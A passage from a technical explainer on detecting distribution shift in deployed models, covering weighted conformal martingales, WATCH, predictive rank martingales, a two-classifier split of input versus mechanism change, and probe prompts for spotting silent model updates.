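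The random forest's false alarms got worse with more data, even though its estimates of the ratio improved, because the test became sensitive to smaller errors in those estimates. Suppose an operator in the traffic example estimates the ratios as 2 and 0.75 instead of 2.5 and 0.625. The weighted old error rate is then 15%, and the remaining 2.5 points look like a mechanism shift. A large enough sample will reveal that gap, though a small one might not. The theory therefore requires the error in the ratio to shrink faster than 1/√K, where K is the number of new examples ranked.

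The true ratio is unknown in real data, so estimates can't be checked against it. Hu and Lei split measurements of aircraft wing noise into two groups by air speed, then removed speed from the inputs. When they estimated the ratio with logistic regression, the test strongly rejected an unchanged mechanism, with p-values of 0.003 or less. When they used a neural network, the p-values were between 0.29 and 0.50. Hu and Lei trusted the neural network more because it was better at telling the groups apart. But its error rate was only 8% to 17%, which suggests that the groups' inputs overlapped little. The large p-values may therefore reflect a lack of comparable data rather than a stable mechanism.

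### Running the tests repeatedly

Except for the kernel test with its guaranteed bands, these tests control false alarms only for a single analysis. An operator who runs one every day at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about every 20 days.

The simplest way to limit the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% is to run each daily test at a level of 0.05/365, or about 0.014%. A resampling test with K redrawn data sets cannot give a p-value below 1/(K + 1), so it would need at least 7,299 redrawn data sets every day. The stricter level also makes changes harder to detect. Hu and Lei's test also relies on a normal approximation, which is usually least accurate at such small probabilities.

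Dividing the allowance does not correct errors in the density ratio. If the operator estimates the ratio only once and the inputs keep shifting, the estimate becomes less and less accurate, and the resulting false alarms can look like a lasting mechanism shift. A continuous monitor therefore has to update the estimate as new inputs arrive, which weighted conformal martingales do.

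## Weighted conformal martingales

A conformal martingale is a betting monitor that doesn't need a model of the old mechanism. It ranks each new observation among earlier ones by how unusual it is, then bets on the ranks. The basic form reacts to input shifts, but weighting the earlier observations by the density ratio can prevent this.

### Betting on ranks

A nonconformity score is a number that measures how unusual an observation is. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) points out in *Betting on Moments* that even a constant satisfies the formal definition, although it would never detect anything. For a model that predicts delivery times, a natural score is the size of its error in minutes.

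Suppose nine earlier deliveries had errors of 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 minutes, and the next delivery has an error of 7. The conformal p-value is the share of the ten scores that are larger than the new one, with ties broken at random:

p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) / 10,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Two scores are larger, and the new score counts as equal to itself, so p is (2 + u)/10, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3.

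Observations are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely, as with independent observations from one fixed distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the monitor adds each observation to the reference set after ranking it, the p-values are also independent. The gambler therefore knows the exact distribution of the p-values when nothing has changed, without knowing the distribution of the errors.

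A simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 the gambler bets on low p-values, so a p-value of 0.25 multiplies the money by 1.25 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average payoff is 1 if nothing has changed, so the product of the payoffs is a test martingale. No payoff exceeds 1.5, so reaching a threshold of 100 takes at least 12 observations.

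Ho and Wechsler (2005), in *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream*, used a bet that pays 0.92 × p^(−0.08). Its payout has no upper limit, and it makes a profit whenever p is below about 0.35. Both bets can miss some changes. If a model's errors become a mix of very small and very large, the p-values gather at both ends of the range but may still average 0.5, in which case the simple bet makes no profit on average in either direction. Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved bets that can detect such changes.

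### Why an input shift raises an alarm

In the traffic example, let the score be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The reference set is large and comes from the first week, when 10% of answers were wrong, so a wrong answer gets a p-value between 0 and 0.1 and a right answer gets one between 0.1 and 1. In the second week, 17.5% of answers are wrong, so 17.5% of the p-values fall below 0.1. The wealth of a gambler who makes small bets on low p-values will therefore grow, although neither the model nor the correct answers have changed.

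A shift towards easier inputs can also raise an alarm, because the p-values become too high. The martingale tests whether the observations are exchangeable, and any change in their distribution breaks exchangeability.

### Vovk's two martingales

In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) splits the evidence against exchangeability into two parts. He considers classification problems in which the label causes the input, and defines concept shift as a change in P(X|Y). In his example, a doctor distinguishes colds, flu and Covid-19 by their symptoms. It is label shift if Covid becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, and concept shift if a new variant causes different symptoms.

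One martingale ranks each example only among examples with the same label, so it is unaffected by changes in how common the labels are. The other gives every example with the same label the same score, so it responds only to the labels. Vovk proves that if the data are exchangeable and the two martingales break ties with separate random numbers, their p-values are independent. The product of the two martingales is then a valid martingale for testing exchangeability. On a logarithmic scale, the total evidence is the evidence for concept shift plus the evidence for label shift.

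Vovk tested this on 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the USPS dataset. An earlier martingale that did not separate the two kinds of shift had grown from 1 to more than 10^18. With the same scores, the concept-shift martingale reached about 10^10, and most of its growth came in the last 2,007 images, which had originally been a separate test set. The label-shift martingale finished higher than the earlier martingale. With the best combination of scores, the product of the concept-shift and label-shift martingales was about 5 × 10^43. Vovk concedes that he chose the betting parameters partly because they worked well on these images, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

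A pure input shift can cause what Vovk calls concept shift, a change in P(X|Y), without any shift in the mechanism P(Y|X). In the traffic example, if the label Y is whether the answer was wrong, the share of hard requests among wrong answers rises from 60% in the first week to 86% in the second, even though P(Y|X) stays the same.

Vovk adds that the grouping variable can be any feature with finitely many values, not only the label. If the operator groups requests by difficulty, the monitor ranks easy requests only against easy ones and hard requests only against hard ones. A change in the mix of easy and hard requests then has no effect, and the martingale can grow only if the error rate changes within a group. This method is a sequential relative of the local permutation test. It needs no density ratio, but the inputs must fall into a small number of groups.

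### How WATCH uses weights

For inputs that do not fall into groups, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, weight each earlier observation by its density ratio. The weighted p-value is

p = Σ wᵢ · [1(vᵢ > v) + u · 1(vᵢ = v)] / Σ wᵢ,

where v is the new score, vᵢ and wᵢ are the score and weight of observation i, and 1(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both sums include the new observation. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

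Suppose that in the delivery example the errors of 6, 8 and 12 minutes came from long trips and the other six from short ones. Long trips have since risen from a third of deliveries to two thirds, so each long trip gets a weight of 2 and each short trip a weight of 0.5. The new delivery, with its error of 7, was also a long trip. The total weight is 11, the two larger errors have a combined weight of 4, and the new one has a weight of 2, so p is (4 + 2u)/11. This is between 0.36 and 0.55, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 without the weights, because an error of 7 minutes is less surprising when most trips are long.

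WATCH runs two martingales side by side:

1. The main martingale starts as an ordinary conformal martingale on the model's errors.
2. An input martingale ranks only the inputs, scoring each by its distance from its nearest neighbours.
3. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH stops adding observations to the main martingale's reference set. It begins training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and converts the classifier's probabilities into density ratios.
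4. The main martingale continues with weighted p-values, and WATCH updates the weights as each new input arrives.

Prinster and colleagues read the cause of a shift from the combination of the two:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts | Stays low | Mild input shift, which the weights have corrected |
| Reacts | Raises an alarm | Extreme input shift, which the weights could not correct |
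| Stays low | Raises an alarm | Mechanism shift |

The "extreme" case includes inputs that barely overlap with the old data. A new input unlike anything in the reference set has a huge density ratio and carries almost all the weight in the formula. The p-value is then close to u, a random number, whatever the model's error was, so the observation would provide no evidence and the martingale would never react to it. Prinster and colleagues therefore set u to 0 when the new observation's share of the weight is too large, which pushes the p-value towards 0 and makes the martingale grow. An alarm raised this way means that the old data cannot show how the model should perform on such inputs, and is not evidence that the mechanism has changed.

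### When the diagnosis is wrong

The main martingale tests the joint null hypothesis that P(Y|X) is unchanged and the estimated density ratio is correct. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these is false, but it does not show which.

The slightly wrong weights from the traffic example, 2 for hard requests and 0.75 for easy ones, make the weighted old error rate 2.5 percentage points too low. The best possible bet on this difference would reach 100 after about 2,000 requests, even with no mechanism shift.

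Prinster and colleagues produced a false alarm of this kind in a simulation where no straight line could separate the old inputs from the new ones. The martingale raised an alarm when they estimated the weights with logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, but not when they used a neural network. They also note that even a suitable classifier has little data just after a shift, so a shift can look harmful at first and benign later.

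An operator can check the weights separately, using only inputs. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a method in which the operator chooses input features and a tolerance for each. The method confirms the weights once every plausible value of each feature's current average is within the tolerance of the weighted old average. If any feature's true current average is outside its tolerance, the chance of ever confirming the weights stays below a chosen limit. With the wrong weights above, the weighted share of hard requests is 40% instead of 50%, so a check on that share with a tolerance of 2 percentage points would almost certainly never confirm them. But the check covers only the chosen features, and it requires weights fixed in advance. WATCH learns its weights during monitoring, so Choi's guarantee does not apply to it.

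Weighting makes the old data less informative even when the weights are correct, because a few heavily weighted observations dominate the ranking. By the variance formula in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), 1,000 correctly weighted first-week requests estimate the second week's error rate about as precisely as 480 requests from the second week. If the average squared weight is infinite, the estimation error no longer shrinks at the usual rate as the reference set grows.

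The diagnosis rule also misclassifies cases where the inputs and the mechanism both change. Both martingales react, so the rule classifies the result as an extreme input shift, even if the changes happen months apart. Suppose a shop's customers become younger in March, and the input martingale reacts and the weights correct for the shift. If a silent update makes the model worse in June, the main martingale raises an alarm, but the rule attributes it to the change in customers because the input martingale has already reacted. The rule can also make the opposite mistake. An input shift too subtle for the nearest-neighbour score to detect could still raise the model's errors, and the rule would classify it as a mechanism shift.

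The main martingale can also stay low when the mechanism has shifted. For example, if a delivery model's predictions used to be five minutes too high and are now five minutes too low, the size of the error and its rank are unchanged, so the martingale does not grow.

### The correction to the theorem

The fifth version of the WATCH paper corrected its main theorem. The first four versions stated that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data, provided the weights are exactly right. This is false, and Prinster and colleagues now give a counterexample with three observations, each either 0 or 1:

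- The first two are fair coin flips.
- If they are 0 and then 1, the third is always 1. If they are 1 and then 0, the third is always 0.
- If the first two match, the third is another fair coin flip.

Each p-value on its own is uniform between 0 and 1. But when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A gambler who bets on a low third p-value only in that case makes an expected profit of 8.3% on the bet, even though the null hypothesis is true. The bets are not fair, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

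The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows a new observation to depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The counterexample violates this condition because its third value depends on whether the 0 or the 1 came first. Independent observations always satisfy the condition, even if their distribution changes over time, so the correction does not affect the null hypothesis that WATCH tests. The messages in a chatbot conversation would generally violate bag sufficiency. Prinster and colleagues report that they found the error while using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory.

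The paper also notes that the theorem does not fully cover the method as Prinster and colleagues ran it. Once WATCH stops adding to the reference set, it compares every new observation with the same reference observations, so the p-values depend on one another and the theorem directly covers only the first weighted p-value. Drawing a new reference set for each observation would restore the guarantee but require a great deal of data. Prinster and colleagues instead assume that the reference set is large enough to match the true distribution of old scores.

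### Experiments with WATCH

In the first experiment, a neural network made predictions from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a dataset of about 33,000 people. After 500 test observations, the sampling shifted towards younger and more educated people, whose outcomes were easier for the model to predict. The model's prediction intervals were designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, and after the shift they contained it more often. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. The weighted intervals also became narrower while still containing about 90% of the true values. These results are averages over 200 random seeds, and results on two other datasets were similar.

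The second experiment used small photographs with artificially changed brightness. When the change was slight and more than half of the images were still clean, the standard martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. The weighted martingale rose but stayed below the threshold at a medium level, with 40% clean images, and raised an alarm at the highest level, with 30% clean images. Across many kinds of mild corruption, it gave about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard one but missed slightly more changes. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Prinster and colleagues mixed some corrupted images into the weighted martingale's reference data to help estimate the weights.

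To measure detection delay, they changed the relation between inputs and labels 100 observations after deployment. They compared WATCH with the risk-tracking methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which they used to track how often the true value fell outside the prediction interval. The table gives the number of observations from the change to the alarm, averaged over 200 seeds.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit on ever giving a false alarm | Risk tracking, same limit | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts, average run length 20,000 | Risk tracking, same average run length |
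|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

When the probability of ever giving a false alarm was limited, WATCH was three to five times as fast as risk tracking. With a fixed average run length, the gap nearly disappeared, and risk tracking was marginally faster on the bike-sharing data. This suggests that much of the initial gap comes from the particular sequential test rather than from any general advantage of ranks over losses. In the average-run-length comparison, WATCH needed under a second of computation per run, while risk tracking needed 82 to 216 seconds.

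The standard martingale was as fast as the weighted one in these tests, with delays of 115, 192 and 170. This is unsurprising because the inputs did not shift, so the weights would mostly have stayed equal. Prinster and colleagues also tested the diagnosis rule on a mild input shift, an extreme input shift and a mechanism shift, and on average it identified each correctly. None of these cases combined an input shift with a mechanism shift, the case in which the rule is most likely to fail.

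### When new data enter the reference set

A standard conformal martingale adds every observation to its reference set, including those that arrive after a change, so the new data start to look normal. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* describes this effect exactly by splitting each rank into a comparison with observations from before the change and one with those from after it.

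Suppose the reference set holds 100 old errors, and after a change every new error is larger than all of them. The first few p-values are close to 0. By the 100th new observation, half of the reference set is new, and the p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. By the 900th, it can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.9. Between those two points, the most a gambler can gain per observation drops from 0.69 nats to 0.11, so a martingale that does not raise an alarm early may never raise one.

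In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations of a harmful label shift, the martingales did not grow when the shift was present from the start, because the shifted data were exchangeable among themselves. When the shift came early in deployment, only a small fraction of the martingales detected an accuracy loss of more than 10%.

WATCH can also have this problem. It freezes its reference set only when the input martingale reacts, so the set keeps filling with new data after a pure mechanism shift. This probably mattered little in the delay experiments, where the reference sets held thousands of observations.

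Freezing the reference set from the start avoids the problem but makes the p-values dependent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a frozen set of 500 scores from harmless prompts, and calls its false-alarm guarantee nominal because it has no proof that the guarantee holds when one set is used repeatedly. Its false-alarm tests drew the "no change" data from the same 500 scores, so the reference set matched the stream perfectly, which would not happen in a real deployment.

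*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes one remedy, a method by Shalev Shaer and colleagues that subtracts a penalty from every bet based on how far the reference set might be from the true distribution. With a standard 95% error band, the average p-value has to move more than 0.04 from 0.5 before a bet is profitable if there are 1,000 reference observations, and more than 0.30 if there are 20. The method's median detection delay also rose about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 observations. Liu and colleagues instead start a new bet at every observation, with stakes that add up to 1 unit. Their version detected changes two to five times as fast after 4,000 to 8,000 observations without a change.

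### Predictive rank martingales

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on one another. In the delivery example, the nine old errors divide the possible values into ten gaps, and the first new error is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls between 6 and 8, that gap is more likely to be one where many errors fall. The second new error therefore has a 2/11 chance of falling there and a 1/11 chance of falling into each of the other nine.

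In general, with n old observations, the chance that new observation number t falls into a given gap is

(1 + number of earlier new observations in that gap) / (n + t).

This holds for any distribution, as long as nothing has changed. A gambler who bets against these probabilities, rather than equal ones, makes fair bets. The product of the payoffs is a predictive rank martingale, and Ville's inequality applies to it exactly, even with a small reference set.

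Kuang and Xia compared two versions with Shaer's method and the standard martingale. The first version bets on whether new scores are generally higher or lower than the old ones, and the second bets on whether they are more or less spread out. In nine simulations with 1,000 reference observations, where the average score rose, the first version needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than Shaer's method to reach an 80% detection rate. When only the spread or shape of the scores changed, the first version and both older methods detected almost nothing within 1,000 observations, while the second version detected nearly every change.

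The differences were much larger with small reference sets. On heavily corrupted photographs, scored by the uncertainty of the model's output, the number of observations needed for an 80% detection rate was:

| Reference images | Predictive rank martingale | Standard martingale | Shaer's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

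A small reference set still limits what any such method can detect. Unlimited new data can reveal the new distribution completely, but it adds nothing to what the operator knows about the old one. Kuang and Xia derive an upper limit on the detection rate from this. With 20 reference observations, a 5% limit on false alarms, and a normally distributed score whose average moves by half a standard deviation, no method valid for every distribution can detect the change more than about 72% of the time, however long it runs.

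Predictive rank martingales also react to input shifts, because their null hypothesis is that the score distribution has not changed. Their formula gives every old observation equal weight, so it does not correct for the dependence between WATCH's weighted p-values. The formula is valid within each group of similar inputs, however. An operator whose requests are all either easy or hard could keep a frozen reference set for each group and multiply the two groups' martingales. The product would not react to changes in the proportion of easy and hard requests. Each group would have its own limit on detection, with the strictest limit for the rarer group.

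## Two classifiers that separate the two kinds of shift

WATCH runs separate martingales on the inputs and on the model's errors, and its diagnosis is least reliable when the inputs and the mechanism both change. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) instead splits the total difference between old and new data into one part from the inputs and one from the mechanism, which add up exactly to the total. Two ordinary classifiers are enough to estimate both parts.

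The analyst pools equal numbers of old and new examples and marks each with its period, Z. One classifier predicts Z from the input X alone, and a second predicts Z from X and the label Y. If the second classifier predicts Z better, the same input must tend to get different labels in the two periods, so the mechanism has changed.

### How the split works

A classifier's log loss on an example is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct period. A classifier that knows nothing gives each period a probability of 1/2, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Write H(Z|X) for the lowest average loss that any classifier could achieve from the input, and H(Z|X, Y) for the lowest from the input and label together. The mutual information between Z and the data is the amount by which the data can reduce the loss:

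I(Z; X) = ln 2 − H(Z|X)

I(Z; X, Y) = ln 2 − H(Z|X, Y)

For a classifier that already has the input, the label allows a further reduction of H(Z|X) − H(Z|X, Y). This is I(Z; Y|X), the part of the change that the inputs cannot explain. Adding it to I(Z; X) cancels H(Z|X), which leaves

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X).

The last term is zero exactly when the label is independent of the period given the input, which is the invariance condition for two periods. The analyst estimates this term by subtracting the second classifier's average loss from the first's on examples not used to train either classifier.

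In the traffic example, let Y be whether the answer was wrong. When the mix moves from 80/20 to 50/50, the input part is 0.051 nats and the mechanism part is zero. If the mix stays at 80/20 and the error rate on hard requests rises from 30% to 67.5%, the input part is zero and the mechanism part is 0.014 nats. The overall error rate is 17.5% in both cases.

The mechanism part is easiest to interpret when every input has a single correct label. Suppose the mix of inputs stays the same and the correct label changes for 30% of them. The first classifier does no better than chance, so its loss is ln 2. The second identifies the period with certainty for the 30% of inputs whose label changed and does no better than chance on the other 70%. Its average loss is 0.7 × ln 2, so the difference is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.208 nats. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.3, the share of inputs whose label changed.

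The measure is much smaller when labels are random. The rise in errors on hard requests affects 20% of the traffic, but the measure is only 2% of ln 2 because one wrong answer is weak evidence about which week it came from.

### Errors in the two classifiers

With ideal classifiers, the mechanism part is zero under any pure input shift, however large. A more obvious method is to train one model on each period and test it on the other period's data, but its score can be above zero under a pure input shift because a model may do badly on unfamiliar inputs. In Oda's simulations of pure input shift, this method's score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of inputs moved apart, while the two-classifier estimate stayed within 0.002 of zero.

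Real classifiers do worse than ideal ones. If the first classifier's expected loss is ε₁ above the minimum and the second's is ε₂ above it, the expected difference between their losses is

I(Z; Y|X) + ε₁ − ε₂.

Neither excess can be negative, so apart from sampling error the estimate is too high by at most ε₁ and too low by at most ε₂. A poor second classifier can therefore hide a mechanism shift, but only a poor input-only classifier can make one appear when there is none.

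Oda constructed an example in which the estimated mechanism shift was 0.024 nats although the mechanism had not changed. The inputs became more spread out while their average stayed the same, a change that logistic regression cannot represent. The label indicated how far an input was from the centre, so it helped the second classifier guess the period. Replacing logistic regression with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, brought the estimate to −0.003 nats.

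This is the density-ratio problem again, because the input-only classifier does the same job as the classifier WATCH uses to compute its weights. In the courier example, the input-only classifier would have to learn that the twelfth decimal digit of the distance reveals the month. No practical classifier would learn this, so the input shift would look like a mechanism shift. The error bound is consistent with the hardness theorem because it depends on ε₁, which nobody can measure exactly on real data. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) cites earlier research that found the two kinds of shift indistinguishable in practice because models have limited complexity.

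A better classifier or more data can help when many features are irrelevant. Oda hid two informative features among irrelevant ones and checked how reliably the estimate ranked mechanism shifts above input shifts. With 6,000 examples from each period, an estimator based on nearest neighbours ranked them perfectly with 32 features but no better than chance with 256. Random forests ranked them perfectly with up to 128 features, and gradient boosting with up to 256. With 12,000 examples from each period, gradient boosting still ranked them perfectly with 512 features.

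For images or text, an analyst would usually run the classifiers on embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent its inputs. Oda (2026) points out in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* that this requires an extra assumption. If easy and hard requests had the same embedding, a change in their mix would look like a mechanism shift, as it did for the operator who logged topic but not difficulty.

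### When a small value says nothing

The input and label together cannot reveal more than ln 2 nats about which of two equally common periods an example came from. The two parts therefore add up to at most ln 2, which gives the overlap bound:

I(Z; Y|X) ≤ ln 2 − I(Z; X).

Suppose all of a shop's old customers wrote in English and all its new ones write in German. The input alone then identifies the period, so I(Z; X) is ln 2 and the mechanism part has to be zero, whether the model answers German questions well or badly.

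Overlap can disappear for trivial reasons. When Oda rotated photographs by 15 to 60 degrees, the input part reached about 99% of ln 2, which left at most 1% for any change in the labels. Rotating by such angles means recomputing the pixels, and the classifier could detect traces of this. The input part was 48% of ln 2 for a 90-degree rotation, which only rearranges the pixels.

The analyst should also leave out inputs such as the date or a running request number. These separate any two periods perfectly, which reduces the mechanism part to zero even if the mechanism has changed. Inputs that appear in both periods can also cause errors. If one copy is in the training data and the other is held out, a classifier that memorizes the first will assign the second to the wrong period.

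### Three outputs

In *What Changed?*, Oda turns this measure into a monitor. It compares a reference window with a sliding window of recent data, and re-estimates both parts after each block of observations. Apart from staying silent, it has three possible outputs:

| Output | Condition | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism changed | The mechanism part is above its threshold and large relative to its standard error | Retrain the model |
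| Inputs changed | Only the input part is above its threshold | Keep the model, and reweight old data for any further training |
| Not comparable | The input part is above 90% of ln 2 | Collect more data or start a new reference window |

If the inputs and the mechanism both change, the monitor reports a mechanism change as long as it can detect one. WATCH's rule would attribute the shift to the inputs. The sizes of the two parts also show the operator how much each contributed.

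### The benchmark

Oda tested the monitor on four types of simulated stream, with ten random seeds each. Each stream had 20,000 observations, and any change came at observation 10,000. In the SEA streams, the change moved the threshold that determined the labels. In the STAGGER streams, it replaced the labeling rule. In the third type, only the inputs changed, and the fourth type had no change.

The comparison included three error-rate monitors (ADWIN, DDM and Page–Hinkley), an input-only domain classifier called D3, and Oda's reimplementation of WATCH. The error-rate monitors ran at their default settings.

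| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Missed mechanism shifts | Delay when detected, in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 0% | None | 500–1,650 |
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 (inputs only) | 0% | All | 1,000 (input shifts) |
| WATCH, reimplemented | 20% | 3 of 5 SEA | 34–5,506 |

The two-classifier monitor also named the right kind of shift every time. But Oda notes that zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. By the same calculation, zero misses in 20 mechanism shifts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 17%.

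Oda then tuned the error-rate monitors on separate streams without a change to eliminate false alarms. DDM gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley stopped giving false alarms only at a threshold that missed every SEA change, and ADWIN still missed 60% of those changes. The remaining tuned monitors raised alarms on the pure input shifts. Those alarms are a failure only if the operator treats every alarm as a reason to retrain, because these monitors are not meant to identify the cause.

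The choice of competing detectors and data streams may also have favoured the new method. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and compared 14 detectors. The most consistent were SEED, STEPD and ABCD, none of which Oda tested. Cerqueira and colleagues also warn that simulated streams are often unrealistic. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) shows that the selection of data can reverse a ranking, since DDM led to better accuracy than CUSUM on one set of three datasets and worse accuracy on another.

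Oda is the sole author of all the papers on this method, so the results still need independent replication. The benchmark did not test the "not comparable" output because its input shifts were too small to trigger it. Moving the ceiling from 90% of ln 2 to 80% or 95% changed no decisions.

### The comparison with WATCH

WATCH was much faster than the two-classifier monitor on sharp changes. It bets after every observation, while the two-classifier monitor needs enough new data to fill much of its window. WATCH detected the STAGGER changes after 34 to 51 observations and identified the pure input shifts after 55 to 103. On the milder SEA changes, it missed three of five and detected the other two after 821 and 5,506 observations. One possible reason is that WATCH's reference set keeps filling with new data after a pure mechanism shift.

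Two of the five streams without a change triggered false alarms at every threshold Oda tried, up to 10,000. This is consistent with the theory because Oda used a CUSUM version, for which a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average run length of only 10,000 observations, and the streams were twice that long. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 20,000 observations, the threshold would have to be 400,000.

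Oda's reimplementation also differed from the original by estimating the density ratios with logistic regression, while Prinster and colleagues used neural networks in their main experiments. This difference could affect the results. Those experiments also used real data and a different mechanism shift, so neither set of results shows how the two methods would compare on the same real deployment.

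### Mosquitoes and a hidden temperature

Oda also used real measurements from the INSECTS collection, introduced in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*. An optical sensor recorded mosquitoes in flight, and the task is to identify their species and sex from 33 features of the signal. Temperature affects how fast the insects beat their wings. The recordings were ordered so that the temperature jumped five times, and temperature was then removed from the features.

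At each jump, Oda found a change in both the inputs (0.26 to 0.31) and the mechanism (0.13 to 0.24). The first, third and sixth segments had nearly the same mechanism, with differences of at most 0.03, matching the temperature's return to similar levels. A single alarm would not provide this useful detail. These results are weak evidence that the monitor detects changes better than its rivals, because every method in the comparison that used the relation between inputs and labels also detected the jumps.

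These mechanism shifts exist partly because temperature is hidden. If temperature were an input, segments at 20°C and 30°C would not overlap, and the right output would be "not comparable".

### Late labels and the value of a diagnosis

The input-only classifier needs no labels, but the second classifier does. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 observations, the monitor detected a mechanism shift 2,300 observations after the change instead of 1,300. With a delay of 2,000, it took 3,300. Input shifts were detected as quickly as before, and there were still no false alarms. A lender that learns of defaults months later would therefore detect mechanism shifts at least that many months late.

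A fixed model's predictions cannot replace the missing labels. If the prediction depends only on the input, it gives no extra information about the period to a classifier that already has the input, so the mechanism part is always zero. An operator who wants to monitor the output mechanism can use the live model's outputs as Y.

The retraining experiment tested whether naming the kind of shift improves decisions. On the SEA streams, a model that never adapted was 86.7% accurate, and retraining after every alarm raised this to 91.7%. Retraining only after the output "mechanism changed" was as accurate as retraining after every alarm on both the SEA and STAGGER streams. It also avoided using new labels on the pure input shift, where retraining barely improved accuracy.

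The saving in labels is doubtful, however. The monitor needs labels for the recent window to estimate the mechanism part, so the operator has probably collected them already. The diagnosis would still save computation and avoid replacing a model that works.

The experiment also left out a simple alternative, a model that keeps learning from every new example. Vaquet and Hinder tested such models with and without a detector that resets them after an alarm, using 500 streams of each type. Resets helped when the labels flipped completely. On SEA, the error was higher in streams where the detector had correctly found the change than with no detector. The resets discarded everything the model had learned, which is more drastic than retraining on a recent window. Still, the result suggests that a correct alarm about a mild mechanism shift is not always worth acting on.

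### The version with a sequential guarantee

All the benchmark figures for the two-classifier monitor come from its windowed version, which repeats a statistical test after every block and has no guaranteed limit on false alarms. Even a single test is hard to calibrate. If the mechanism hasn't changed, two ideal classifiers make identical predictions, so the difference in their losses and its standard error shrink to zero. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) and *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describe the same difficulty in measuring how much a variable improves a prediction, where the usual normal approximation fails if the true improvement is zero.

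*Evidence Before Expansion* (Oda, 2026) replaces the repeated tests with an e-process. The monitor freezes both classifiers before each block arrives. For each new observation, it then bets that the second classifier's loss will be lower than the first's by more than a chosen threshold. If the expected difference never exceeds the threshold, these bets are fair and Ville's inequality applies.

This guarantee applies to the classifiers the monitor has trained, not to the true value of I(Z; Y|X). In Oda's constructed example, the false difference of 0.024 nats was 3.4% of ln 2. A monitor with a threshold of 1% of ln 2 would eventually raise an alarm there even though the mechanism had not changed, and the alarm would correctly reject the monitor's own null hypothesis. Sequential tests are especially vulnerable to such errors because the data keep accumulating, as He and Sutherland (2026) warn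 in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*.

A single e-process also reacts slowly after a long stable period, like any bet that has run since the first day. Keeping only the most recent bets would make it faster but invalidate the guarantee. Oda instead keeps several e-processes that started at different times, roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on blocks ago. The r-th e-process ever started gets a share of the false-alarm allowance proportional to 1/r², so the shares never add up to more than the full allowance, however long the monitor runs.

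The benefit of valid sequential methods is clearest for borderline changes. When the true difference was close to the threshold, repeated ordinary tests reached a decision in 64% of runs, but their accuracy was close to chance. Valid sequential methods remained undecided in 90% to 97% of runs. On clear changes, the sequential methods took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as the ordinary tests.

Oda tested the version with restarts in a system that adds a new model when it finds a new mechanism. On a simulated stream with several abrupt changes of mechanism, the system never added a model wrongly, but it had only 1.0 models, apparently because it almost never gathered enough evidence to add a second. Its accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for a version that tested each batch once and had no sequential guarantee.

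## Detecting silent updates with fixed probe prompts

Weighted martingales and two-classifier monitors have to correct for a mix of inputs that nobody controls. A customer who suspects a silent update can avoid this problem by sending the hosted model the same probe prompts this week and next week. P(X) is then identical in both weeks, so any difference between the two sets of replies, beyond chance, must come from the output mechanism, and an ordinary two-sample test can detect it. She needs no density ratio or labels, and the hardness theorem does not apply because every input repeats exactly.

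The remaining difficulties are more practical. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, long replies are hard to compare, and every query costs money. The choice of prompts can also make the results misleading.

### A test that contained only primes

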